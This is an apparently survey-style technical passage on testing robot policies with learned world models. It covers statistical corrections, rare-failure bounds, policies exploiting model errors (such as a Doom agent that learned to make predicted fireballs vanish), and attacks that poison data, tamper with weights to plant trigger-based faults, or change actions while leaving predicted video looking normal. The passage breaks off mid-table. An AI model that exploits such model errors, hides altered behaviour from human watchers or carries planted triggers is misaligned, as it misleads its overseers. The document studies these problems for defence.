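A world model can rank policies correctly and still overstate their success rates by ten or twenty percentage points, so a developer who needs the rate itself has to run trials on the real robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy. Rollouts in the world model cost much less, and statisticians have developed methods that use a small number of real trials to correct the estimate from a large number of rollouts.

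### Correcting the rollouts

The developer runs $n$ real trials and starts a closed-loop rollout of the same policy from each of the same scenes. Every pair gives a real outcome $Y_i$ and a predicted outcome $f_i$, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The developer then runs $N$ further rollouts from other scenes, with outcomes $\tilde f_j$, and calculates

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

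The first term is the success rate in the model, and the second corrects it by the average error in the paired trials. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that this approach gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the predictions were made. If the model is too optimistic by 15 points, the 15 points appear in both terms and cancel. The variance is

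$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the predicted outcomes and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the differences between real and predicted outcomes. More rollouts shrink only the first part. The second depends on how often the robot and the model disagree.

Suppose 50 paired trials turn out like this, and 1,000 further rollouts succeed 72% of the time:

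| | Model succeeds | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 27 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 8 | 12 |

The robot succeeded in 30 trials (60%), and the model predicted success in 35 (70%). The corrected estimate is therefore $0.72 + (0.60 - 0.70) = 0.62$. Its standard error is 0.066, only slightly below the 0.069 from the real trials alone, because the 11 trials where the model's prediction was wrong add noise.

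A weight on the model's outcomes reduces this noise. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a tuned version of the method:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{extra}} - \bar f_{\text{paired}}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_f^2}$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average real outcome, and the other two averages are the model's success rates in the extra and the paired scenes. In the example, the model succeeded more often in the extra scenes (72%) than in the paired ones (70%), which suggests that the 50 paired scenes were a little harder than usual. The formula therefore adds part of that gap to the measured real success rate. The covariance is $27/50 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.12$ and the weight is 0.54, so the estimate is $0.60 + 0.54 \times 0.02 = 0.61$.

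This is the same calculation as the older method of control variates, in which a cheap measurement with a known average sharpens an expensive one that correlates with it. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the real outcomes and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and predicted outcomes across trials, 0.53 in the example.

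| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 0.60 | 0.069 | 50 |
| Plain correction | 0.62 | 0.066 | 55 |
| Tuned correction | 0.61 | 0.059 | 69 |

The 1,000 rollouts alone would give a success rate of 0.72 with a much smaller standard error of 0.014, but this is the success rate in the model, which may differ from the real one.

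A million more rollouts would barely help, since the 50 trials would then be equivalent to 70 real trials instead of 69. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give the general rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With plenty of predictions, the number of real trials needed falls to about $1-\rho^2$ of the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes. If that correlation is 0.53 for each of two policies, the 356 trials per policy would fall to about 254. They also point out that when predicted and real outcomes are both recorded as success or failure, no other unbiased method can do better in large samples.

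### Agreement has to hold trial by trial

High correlations between policy averages, like those in the previous section, don't establish this saving. Suppose the 50 trials had instead come out like this:

| | Model succeeds | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 21 | 9 |
| Robot fails | 14 | 6 |

The robot again succeeds in 60% of the trials and the model predicts success in 70%, so this policy would sit at the same point on a plot of real against predicted success rates. But the model now predicts success in 70% of the scenes where the robot succeeded and in 70% of those where it failed, so the correlation across trials and the best weight are both zero. Applying the plain correction would increase the standard error from 0.069 to 0.096. The high correlation that Tu and colleagues found between policy averages is compatible with either table.

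*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) reports a similar gap. Ariq and Ahmad hoped that a model would make similar errors for two policies starting from the same state, so that subtracting one result from the other would cancel the errors. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure. The model ranked the policies well, with a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) of 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. But the errors for two policies from the same starting state had average correlations of only 0.007 and 0.090, and matching the starting states changed the spread of the differences by less than 3%. The likely reason is that two policies soon move differently, and the model then makes different errors for each.

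A small preprint directly tested whether good rankings save trials, using a simulator in place of reality. Its method for picking the best policy combined the model with real outcomes. This method needed a quarter fewer test episodes than real outcomes alone for the walker, and no fewer for the cheetah. With the largest test budget on the walker, a method that ignored the model chose better policies.

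Even a perfect model can save only a limited number of real trials if the outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in half of the scenes and 30% of the time in the others. A single rollout from a perfect model has the right chance of success but doesn't reproduce the luck of the real trial, so the correlation between their outcomes is only 0.375. With these predictions, 50 real trials are worth at most 58 trials without a model. If the developer averages many rollouts from each scene, the prediction becomes the chance of success, 0.9 or 0.3. The correlation rises to 0.61, and the 50 trials are worth up to 80. Averaging is therefore an easy improvement, as long as the developer also does it for the extra scenes.

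### Savings in robot experiments

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the plain correction to a real robot arm. Their method, SureSim, used a conventional simulator. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a photograph. For each estimate they drew 60 objects, made real attempts from five positions per object, and scored partial success from 0 to 1. They also averaged 20 simulated attempts around each real position to reduce the effect of luck.

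The correlation was 0.72. With 700 additional simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which the team equates to saving more than 25% of the real trials. The variance formula for the tuned version would predict a saving of nearly half. Part of the difference comes from SureSim's stronger guarantee, since its intervals are valid for any number of trials, whereas the usual ones rely on an approximation for large samples.

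The saving can depend on a single starting position, as it did for a second policy, π0. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the team saved over 20% of the real trials. One of those positions was hard both in reality and in the simulator. Without it, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator apparently added little beyond showing that one position was hard, which a developer could also learn from a handful of real attempts.

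*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used control variates and reports a much larger saving in one case and almost none in another. The large saving came in estimating how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections. The data were 138 real drives, a simulated version of each that a neural network reconstructed from the recording, and 781 further simulated drives. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9, and the 138 pairs, combined with the further simulations, were as informative as 807 real drives. A perfect simulator could have raised that number to at most 919, the total number of scenes. However, the simulator's task was easier than predicting a new scene with a world model, because it started from a recording of the same drive under the same policy.

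In the other case, a four-legged robot followed speed commands. With 200 paired trials and a correlation of 0.07, the simulator saved almost no real trials. The team then set aside 50 of the pairs to train a small network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper says matching the improvement without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but this figure seems to leave out the pairs used to train the network. The variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%, equivalent to adding 13 trials to the 200.

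Neither team used a learned world model that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions, and Badithela and colleagues name this as future work. Such a model could make extra scenes much less work to add, since nobody has to build them. For each task, the developer has to measure whether the model's results match the robot's often enough in individual trials.

The weight $\lambda$ also has to be estimated from the 50 trials, which is a problem when trials are few. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that the guarantee in *PPI++*, that its intervals always improve on those from real data alone, holds only for large samples. For normally distributed outcomes, the tuned estimate beats real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.14 for 50 trials and 0.24 for 20. Success and failure aren't normally distributed, so these thresholds are rough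 guides.

The usual formula always gives a smaller error than for real trials alone, even if the model's outcomes are random. In a test on protein data with 20 labelled examples, the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the ordinary ones. Mani and colleagues recommend calculating the weight from one half of the trials and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. In the worked example, the correlation of 0.53 is well above the threshold, but with only 50 trials the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.3 and 0.7. Combined with the model, the 50 trials might therefore be worth between 55 and 100 real trials alone.

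### When the correction is valid

The correction assumes that the paired scenes and the extra scenes both come from the system's operating conditions. The safest way to ensure this is to collect one list of scenes from the real workplace and pick at random the ones to try on the robot. Choosing scenes because they are quick to set up can bias the estimate. Suppose half of the scenes are easy, with a success rate of 85% in reality and 90% in the model, and half are hard, with 35% in reality and 55% in the model. If an engineer tries only easy scenes on the robot, the correction is 5 points and the plain estimate is 67.5%. The true rate is 60%, and the standard error does not reveal the mistake. SureSim met this condition only approximately, because its extra objects came from a public collection rather than from the set tested on the robot.

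The policy and the model, including its judge and sampling settings, also have to stay the same throughout, and the model must not have been trained on the paired trials. After a policy update, the old pairs only describe the errors for the previous policy. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) makes some use of old data by training a network on results from earlier policies, other places or simulators. The network predicts the outcome in a given scene, and its predictions replace $f$. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4% in driving and manipulation tests. The network can learn from any data, but the correction still requires new real trials of the current policy, in scenes from the conditions where it will work.

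Finally, the trials have to be independent. Attempts in the same session may share a camera position, an operator or a worn gripper pad. If outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.1, 50 attempts split evenly across five sessions give about as much information as 26 independent ones.

### Rare failures

For a policy that almost never fails, the question is how large the failure rate could be after a run of trials without a failure. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

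$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 100 real trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To claim a rate under 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 real trials without a failure. At one minute each, these take 50 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene. Proving that a car is safe by counting miles driven is slow for the same reason.

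The policy also has to be considerably better than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 3,000 trials on average, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. The developer could instead plan a test that allows one failure, but that test would need about 4,700 trials. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because extending the test after a failure raises the chance of a false claim.

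The correction from paired trials helps little here. If all the real trials and all the rollouts succeed, both variances are zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if a finite number of trials left no uncertainty. Luo, Yang and colleagues limit their method to average performance and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work.

More rollouts can't fill the gap, because some failures may never appear in the model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, uses the term outcome preservation for the property that a rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real attempt would have. Success bias violates it in the dangerous direction. The real failure rate is the sum of two parts:

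$$p = p_{\text{shown}} + p_{\text{missed}}$$

Here $p_{\text{shown}}$ covers failures that the model would reproduce, and $p_{\text{missed}}$ covers those that it would show as successes. After 100,000 clean rollouts, $p_{\text{shown}}$ is probably below 3 in 100,000. But if the developer has run only 300 clean real trials, $p_{\text{missed}}$ could still be 1 in 100. If the developer knew that the model reproduces at least half of all failures, they could limit the total to 6 in 100,000. But to establish that share, they would need a representative sample of rare real failures, which they don't have.

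A model is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a Go2, a four-legged robot, whose policy fails about 3.6 times in 10,000. With randomly chosen scenes, it takes roughly 2,800 rollouts to see one failure on average. The paper therefore chooses scenes where failure is more likely and corrects for that choice, a technique called importance sampling:

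$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, F_i$$

$F_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_i$ is the probability of that attempt's scene in normal operation divided by its probability in the test.

The same approach works for real trials. Suppose the model predicts that the arm often drops mugs lying on their side, which appear in 1% of the scenes in the warehouse. The developer uses 500 of 1,000 real trials to test these scenes, so each of those 500 trials has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. If 15 of them fail and none of the 500 ordinary trials do, the estimated failure rate is $15 \times 0.02 / 1000$, or 3 in 10,000. A thousand randomly chosen trials would probably have included no failure of this kind, while the developer now has 15 to study.

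The estimate remains unbiased even if the model misjudged which scenes are risky, as long as every kind of scene had some chance of being selected. But a failure that the model can't represent would go unnoticed in the ordinary scenes, and 500 failure-free trials are only enough to bound the failure rate there at about 6 in 1,000. To claim a rate under 1 in 1,000, the developer would still need about 3,000 failure-free real trials in those scenes.

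## When planning, training or an attacker exploits the model's errors

The methods for reducing the number of real trials assume that the policy stays fixed while the developer tests it. But planning and training search for whatever scores highest in the model, and some of the highest scores may come from the model's mistakes. In their survey of manipulation, Wang and colleagues warn that a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them.

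### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 100 ways of picking up a cup, each worth 50 points. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 estimates will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 25 points, above the average. The planner therefore chooses a plan with an estimated value of about 75 points that is worth only 50. Testing the model on randomly picked plans would not reveal this overestimate, because the errors on those plans average out to zero.

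A longer search makes the disappointment larger. With 10 plans the winner looks worth 65 points, and with 10,000 it looks worth 89. (Similar plans share some of their errors, so 10,000 of them usually offer fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a lucky estimate.)

So far the search has done no harm, because all the plans are equally good. If their true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chosen plan is about 6 points better than average, although the model predicts a 28-point advantage.

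Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score does harm when the model's errors are larger for unfamiliar plans. Suppose 90 out of 100 plans resemble the training data. Each is really worth 60 points, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. The other 10 use unusual movements and are really worth 30 points each, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 30. The highest predicted score among the familiar plans will be about 67. Each unusual plan has an 11% chance of beating that, so the planner picks an unusual plan about two times in three. Its choices are really worth about 40 points on average, compared with 57 for plans picked at random.

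Good results on ordinary actions therefore offer little protection. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's confidence can be well calibrated on average but not for the plans that a planner selects. The problem can be worse when training a policy than when planning, because thousands of updates in a row can push the policy towards the same mistake.

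### The agent that made fireballs disappear

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) ran into this problem in *World Models* when training an agent for the video game Doom. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

An encoder trained on 10,000 recorded games of random play learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network then learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Finally, a controller with only 1,088 parameters learned entirely inside this model, without playing the actual game.

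In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting during some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the actual game. The controller also received the network's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

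To fix this, they made the model less predictable. The model produces a probability distribution for the next state, and a temperature setting, $\tau$, controls how random the draws from it are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each controller in 100 actual games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
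| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controller with the best score in the model had the worst score in the game, slightly below random play. Across the five temperatures, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.7. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the game than in the model and beat the best published score, 820. Raising the temperature helps because it makes the model's predictions more random, so a trick that depends on an exact sequence of them no longer works reliably. At 1.30, the model was so erratic that the controller learned less from it.

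The result at the lowest temperature, 0.10, has a different explanation from the vanishing fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber say that at this setting, whatever the agent does, the predicted monsters fail to shoot, because the model never switches to the outcomes in which a fireball forms. The controller had nothing to exploit, since the danger was missing and almost any behaviour earned a near-perfect score. A developer who sees only the model's scores can't tell whether the controller exploited the model or the model left out the danger.

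Finding the right temperature also required the actual game, because the highest scores in the model came at the wrong temperature. But training in the model didn't require the model to get every detail right. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, reports that the model couldn't keep track of the number of monsters.

### Penalising doubt, or stopping at it

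Janner and colleagues introduced short rollouts from real states, which limit how far a policy can move from the recorded data. These rollouts don't help if the model's error comes early. If a rollout starts with the fingers at the rim of the cup, the model can wrongly predict a successful grasp within a step or two.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, therefore make doubtful predictions unattractive. Both are for offline training, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and no new experience can correct the model. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

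$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward in the model, $u$ is a warning signal such as ensemble disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty comes with a guarantee under one condition. At each step, the model may predict the wrong next state and so overestimate the reward still to come. If $\lambda u$ is always at least as large as that overestimate, the sum of the penalties is at least as large as the total overestimate. The penalised score of any policy is then no higher than its real score:

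$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

A policy can't get a high penalised score by exploiting errors, because the penalty always costs at least as much as the error gains.

In the example with 90 familiar and 10 unusual plans, suppose $u$ equals the standard deviation of the model's error. With $\lambda = 1$, the chance of choosing an unusual plan falls from 67% to about 15%, and with $\lambda = 2$ it falls to about 1%.

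MOReL stops the rollout instead. If the doubt about a step exceeds a threshold $c$, the next state is an artificial one called HALT:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \text{HALT} & \text{if } u(s_t,a_t) > c \\ \text{the model's prediction} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rollout never leaves HALT and earns a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step there. Suppose a policy discovers a movement with a doubt of 4, after which the model wrongly predicts 10 points of reward. With $\lambda = 1$, MOPO's penalty reduces the reward to 6, so the policy still learns the movement. MOReL sends the rollout to HALT before the false reward arrives if $c$ is below 4. If $c$ is 5, though, MOReL doesn't intervene and the policy keeps all 10 points. If $c$ is very low, the policy can do little except repeat what is in the recordings.

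Both methods depend on $u$, so neither would discourage a grasp that the model confidently but wrongly predicts will succeed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also cite the paper on a later method, COMBO, which reports that explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough in some settings to make the trained policies worse.

### Legged robots trained from recordings

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The system, since renamed RWM-U, predicts the robot's own body measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, and doesn't use a camera. It reads the last 32 steps, at 50 steps a second, and learns to predict 8 steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in as input. Five output networks share the rest of the model, and their disagreement serves as $u$.

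The team trained walking policies with different values of $\lambda$ and then tested them outside the model. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but in the test the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With $\lambda$ at 2.0 or above, the policies were too cautious because they stayed very close to familiar states. Only values in between gave good results. Li, Krause and Hutter report that they ran a policy trained this way on the physical robot, and that as far as they know it was the first walking policy learned purely from recordings with a learned model and successfully deployed on hardware.

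In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026), an independent researcher, later rebuilt the released model and checked that the rebuilt version's outputs and training gradients matched the original's exactly. He found that the disagreement ranked errors very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but understated their size. 68% of errors should fall within one predicted standard deviation, but only 4.6% did. If the errors were normally distributed, the predicted spread was about a seventeenth of the true one.

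Ranking steps by $u$ is enough to tell safer ones from riskier ones, but the penalty also depends on the size of $u$. If $u$ in the example of the 100 plans were a tenth of the true spread, $\lambda = 1$ would reduce the chance of an unusual plan only from 67% to 61%, and it would take $\lambda = 20$ to have the intended effect of $\lambda = 2$. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another, and developers have to tune it against real results, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with the temperature.

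Singh also found that the released code penalises the standard deviation of the five predictions, although the paper's formula uses the variance. The first author confirmed that the team intended to use the standard deviation. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so following the formula would make the penalty ten times weaker. The network that predicts falls was trained only on recorded states, not on the model's rollouts. Policy training relies on this network to detect every fall in the model, so the policy can exploit the network's mistakes too.

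Singh found that a model can become more accurate and still produce worse policies. He trained 18 copies of the released model a little further on data from a physics simulation he had built by hand. All 18 then predicted that simulation better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But when he trained policies in each copy and tested them in the simulation, 13 copies produced policies that failed, whereas the original model produced one that walked. At the original learning rate, 20 extra training steps were enough to make the resulting policies fail. Every model he trained from scratch on the released recordings or his own data also produced policies that fell over or stood still.

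Singh did not test a physical robot, and the released recordings cover only 200 seconds of a single gait on flat ground. The failures may also have causes other than exploitation. But they show that a developer can't assume a world model is still fit for training policies just because its prediction error fell after an update. Singh also tested whether any check on the model predicts which copies give good policies, but the formal tests were inconclusive. In a secondary test, he took a policy already known to walk and ran it inside each copy, and this simple check ranked the copies well.

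### Policies that follow instructions

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers first train them to imitate people and then improve them by trial and error. Several teams now do the trial and error in a video world model.

*WMPO* (2025) trains the policy entirely inside such a model. The model predicts images because the policy was originally trained on images. *WMPO* also adapts the model to how the policy actually moves ("policy behaviour alignment"), including clumsy approaches that expert recordings rarely contain.

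*WoVR* (2026), the predecessor of *WoVR+*, identifies hallucination during closed-loop rollouts as a central obstacle. It reduces the number of steps over which errors can compound and keeps adapting the model to the changing policy. The paper reports effective training on a simulated benchmark and on real tabletop tasks. Its stated limitations are that it offers no theory of how hallucinations spread into the trained policy and hardly explores much longer tasks or mobile robots.

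As the policy improves, its actions drift away from those in the recordings. The model needs continual adaptation because it must increasingly predict the results of actions it never trained on. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) alternates between improving the policy and updating the model. The policy trains in the model and then runs in the reference environment, and the team adds the new recordings to the model's training data. The model also predicts whether each attempt succeeds, which provides the reward for training the policy. After two rounds, success on a real robot had risen by 36.7% on one task and 26.6% on another.

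Those gains match 11 and 8 extra successes in 30 attempts, so they are probably percentage points from about 30 trials per policy. If so, each gain has a standard error of up to 13 points, which makes the first hard to attribute to luck and the second less certain.

Ha and Schmidhuber proposed this loop in 2018 for tasks too hard to explore through random play. Training a policy in the model can make the policy worse if the model's training data lacks recordings of that policy's own failures. This happened in PlayWorld with a model trained on human demonstrations.

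### Measuring the gap again

A validation result applies to the policy that the developer tested, and training replaces that policy. After each round of training, the developer should therefore run the new policy in the model and on the robot and compare the success rates. Let $P_k$ be the success rate in the model after round $k$ and $R_k$ the real one. If the model never turns a success into a failure, the share of failures that it shows as successes is

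$$b_k = \frac{P_k - R_k}{1 - R_k}$$

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Round of training | In the model | On the robot | Gap | Failures shown as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 13% |
| 1 | 76% | 66% | 10 points | 29% |
| 2 | 87% | 72% | 15 points | 54% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 88% |

The gap in the last column gives the earliest warning, because it grew from the first round on, while the real success rate was still rising. If the model's success bias had stayed constant, the gap would have shrunk as the policy improved, since there were fewer failures left to misrepresent. Training was turning failures that the model correctly predicted into failures that it wrongly predicted as successes.

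The growth of the gap is also easier to detect than the fall in real success. If each real rate comes from 50 trials, the fall from 72% to 60% has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could well be chance. The growth of the gap from 15 to 35 points is much larger and has almost the same standard error, because thousands of rollouts make the model's own rates very precise.

In this case, the developer should keep the policy from round 2 and add the failures from round 3 to the model's training data. The developer should use the real trials to test the model before training it on them.

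To test a planner, Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend taking a fixed set of candidate plans from one starting state and evaluating each one in both the model and an independent reference. The developer can then count the unsafe plans that the model rated as safe, and measure how much worse the model's top-rated plan is than the best plan in the set. They present this as a recommendation, not yet an established standard.

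Randomly chosen plans are a useful comparison. In the first example, random plans have an average error of zero, while the chosen plans are overestimated by 25 points. This difference shows that the search is selecting plans the model overestimates, which an average over all the plans would hide. The test also has to use the planner's full settings, because a search over 10,000 candidates finds errors that a search over 100 misses.

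### When somebody tampers with the model on purpose

An optimiser finds a model's errors by accident. An attacker can look for them deliberately or create new ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide the targets by where they sit in the system:

| What an attacker may change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Training recordings | The model learns to leave something dangerous out of its predictions |
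| Camera images and other sensor data | The model starts its rollouts from the wrong scene |
| Rewards or goals | The planner chooses badly although the predictions are right |
| The model's weights | The model behaves normally until a certain cue appears |
| Data for later updates | A sound model becomes a faulty one through its own retraining |

These attacks require different kinds of access. Someone who can place an object in front of a camera can't necessarily edit the model's weights. The developer of a robot arm that works behind a fence has less reason to worry about objects placed by strangers than the developer of a delivery robot.

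The survey contains very few figures for how much the attacks reduce performance, but one can be calculated from an experiment in which Lambert and colleagues altered the last layer of a cart model. The alteration, which the survey counts as a form of weight tampering, reduced the controller's reward by 44% without making the model's predictions worse. A check of prediction error on stored data may therefore miss a sabotaged model.

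Most of the other evidence comes from simulations or from tests in which no robot or vehicle acted on the model's output. In one study, a model trained on tampered driving videos left a clearly visible rider out of its forecast, and a driving policy built on that model planned paths that didn't avoid the rider, though nobody executed them. In another, researchers altered the physical surroundings of a real car's sensors and changed the path its software planned, without a crash. The survey warns against ranking attacks by strength, because the studies give their attackers different permissions and amounts of knowledge.

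The damage an attack does to the predictions is also a poor guide to how much it harms the robot's behaviour. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) corrupted the predicted futures of one robot system and found little effect on its success, apparently because it hardly relied on them when choosing actions. They did impair a different system, which plans with its predictions, by tampering with its observations. Li, Yang and Wang (2026) studied systems in which one network predicts both the future and the action. They found attacks that changed the actions but left the predicted future almost the same, so a person watching the predicted video would see nothing unusual. They didn't test whether an independent safety monitor would have noticed.

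To protect the data first, the survey recommends recording where each item came from, who labelled it and which version of the model used it, and quarantining new recordings until somebody has checked them. Deleting everything unusual would be a mistake, because the model needs to learn from events such as an emergency stop or a dropped glass. At run time, the system can compare its sensors. If the camera shows the arm standing still while the joint sensors detect movement, the robot should look again or slow down before planning.

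Uncertainty penalties are a weak defence against a deliberate attack. The evidence for them comes from accidental errors, and an attacker who knows how the uncertainty is measured can try to keep it low. Testing a defence only against a fixed attack or random noise doesn't show whether it works against an attacker who adapts to it. The measured gap between predicted and real success can also miss an attack, because a model that misbehaves only when a certain cue appears will pass any number of trials without that cue.

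The developer should also plan the repair in advance. Removing a tampered image restores the input but doesn't undo any training that used the image. In one simulated experiment described in the survey, the world model's weights never changed, but a policy trained on the model's corrupted predictions kept the fault when it ran in the original environment. Restoring a clean copy of the model would not have fixed that policy. To recover, the developer needs records of which policies and models learned from which data, so that it can return all the affected ones to versions from before the tampering and retest them together.

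## Keeping the robot safe when the model is in doubt

A developer can take days to repair a faulty model or policy, but a robot in the middle of a movement has to respond within a fraction of a second. When a warning signal rises, the system has six main options:

| Response | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and keep watching | The doubt concerns something harmless, such as the background | The doubt concerns contact or a person |
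| Replan sooner | A new image will reveal the error | The arm blocks the camera's view |
| Slow down | The robot needs more time to notice an error | The task needs momentum, or something is moving towards the robot |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A known movement is safe, such as backing out the way the arm came in | Something has moved into the way |
| Stop | The robot and its load are stable at rest | The robot is balancing, pressing on something or moving too fast |
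| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely | The danger is seconds away |

Slowing down is an often underrated way to give the robot more time to observe. An arm that would reach a person's hand in 0.4 seconds takes 1.6 seconds at a quarter of the speed, which leaves time for several more camera images. Asking a person for help takes longer, so the robot usually has to stop first.

### Why stopping is not always safe

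Stopping a robot can be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride topples over. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep pressing. Stopping also takes distance. A robot moving at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$ travels another $v^2/2a$. At 2 metres per second and 4 metres per second squared, that is half a metre, so a robot 40 centimetres from a glass door will hit it even if it brakes at once. If it had braked half a second earlier, when it was 1.4 metres away, it would have stopped 0.9 metres short of the door.

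*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if a backup action such as braking avoids failure and brings the robot to a state where it can stay safe. The system therefore has to intervene while the robot's state is still recoverable, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

### A latent safety filter, step by step

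A latent safety filter uses the world model to estimate when that moment comes. It has three parts.

The first is a margin to failure, $\ell(z)$. People label the recorded frames that show a failure, such as a toppled vase, and a network learns to map a latent state $z$ to a number that is positive if the scene is safe and negative if it is a failure.

The next part is a value function, which gives the worst margin that the robot will encounter from now on if it takes the best possible actions:

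$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

Here $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. If $V(z)$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. Engineers call this kind of calculation reachability analysis. There are far too many latent states to calculate each value exactly, so engineers train a network to approximate the values, using reinforcement learning inside the world model. The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

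The last part is a rule for when to use the fallback policy. If the policy's proposed action leads to a state with a value above a small threshold $\delta$, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over for that step.

Suppose a wheeled robot is 90 cm from a glass door and moving at 30 cm per step. It can keep its speed or brake, and braking makes it 10 cm per step slower from that step on. The margin is the distance to the door, the threshold is 5 cm, and the policy always proposes keeping the current speed.

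| Step | Now | After the proposed action | Margin there | Value there | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 cm away, speed 30 | 60 cm away, speed 30 | 60 cm | 30 cm | Allow |
| 2 | 60 cm away, speed 30 | 30 cm away, speed 30 | 30 cm | 0 cm | Brake instead |
| 3 | 40 cm away, speed 20 | 20 cm away, speed 20 | 20 cm | 10 cm | Allow |

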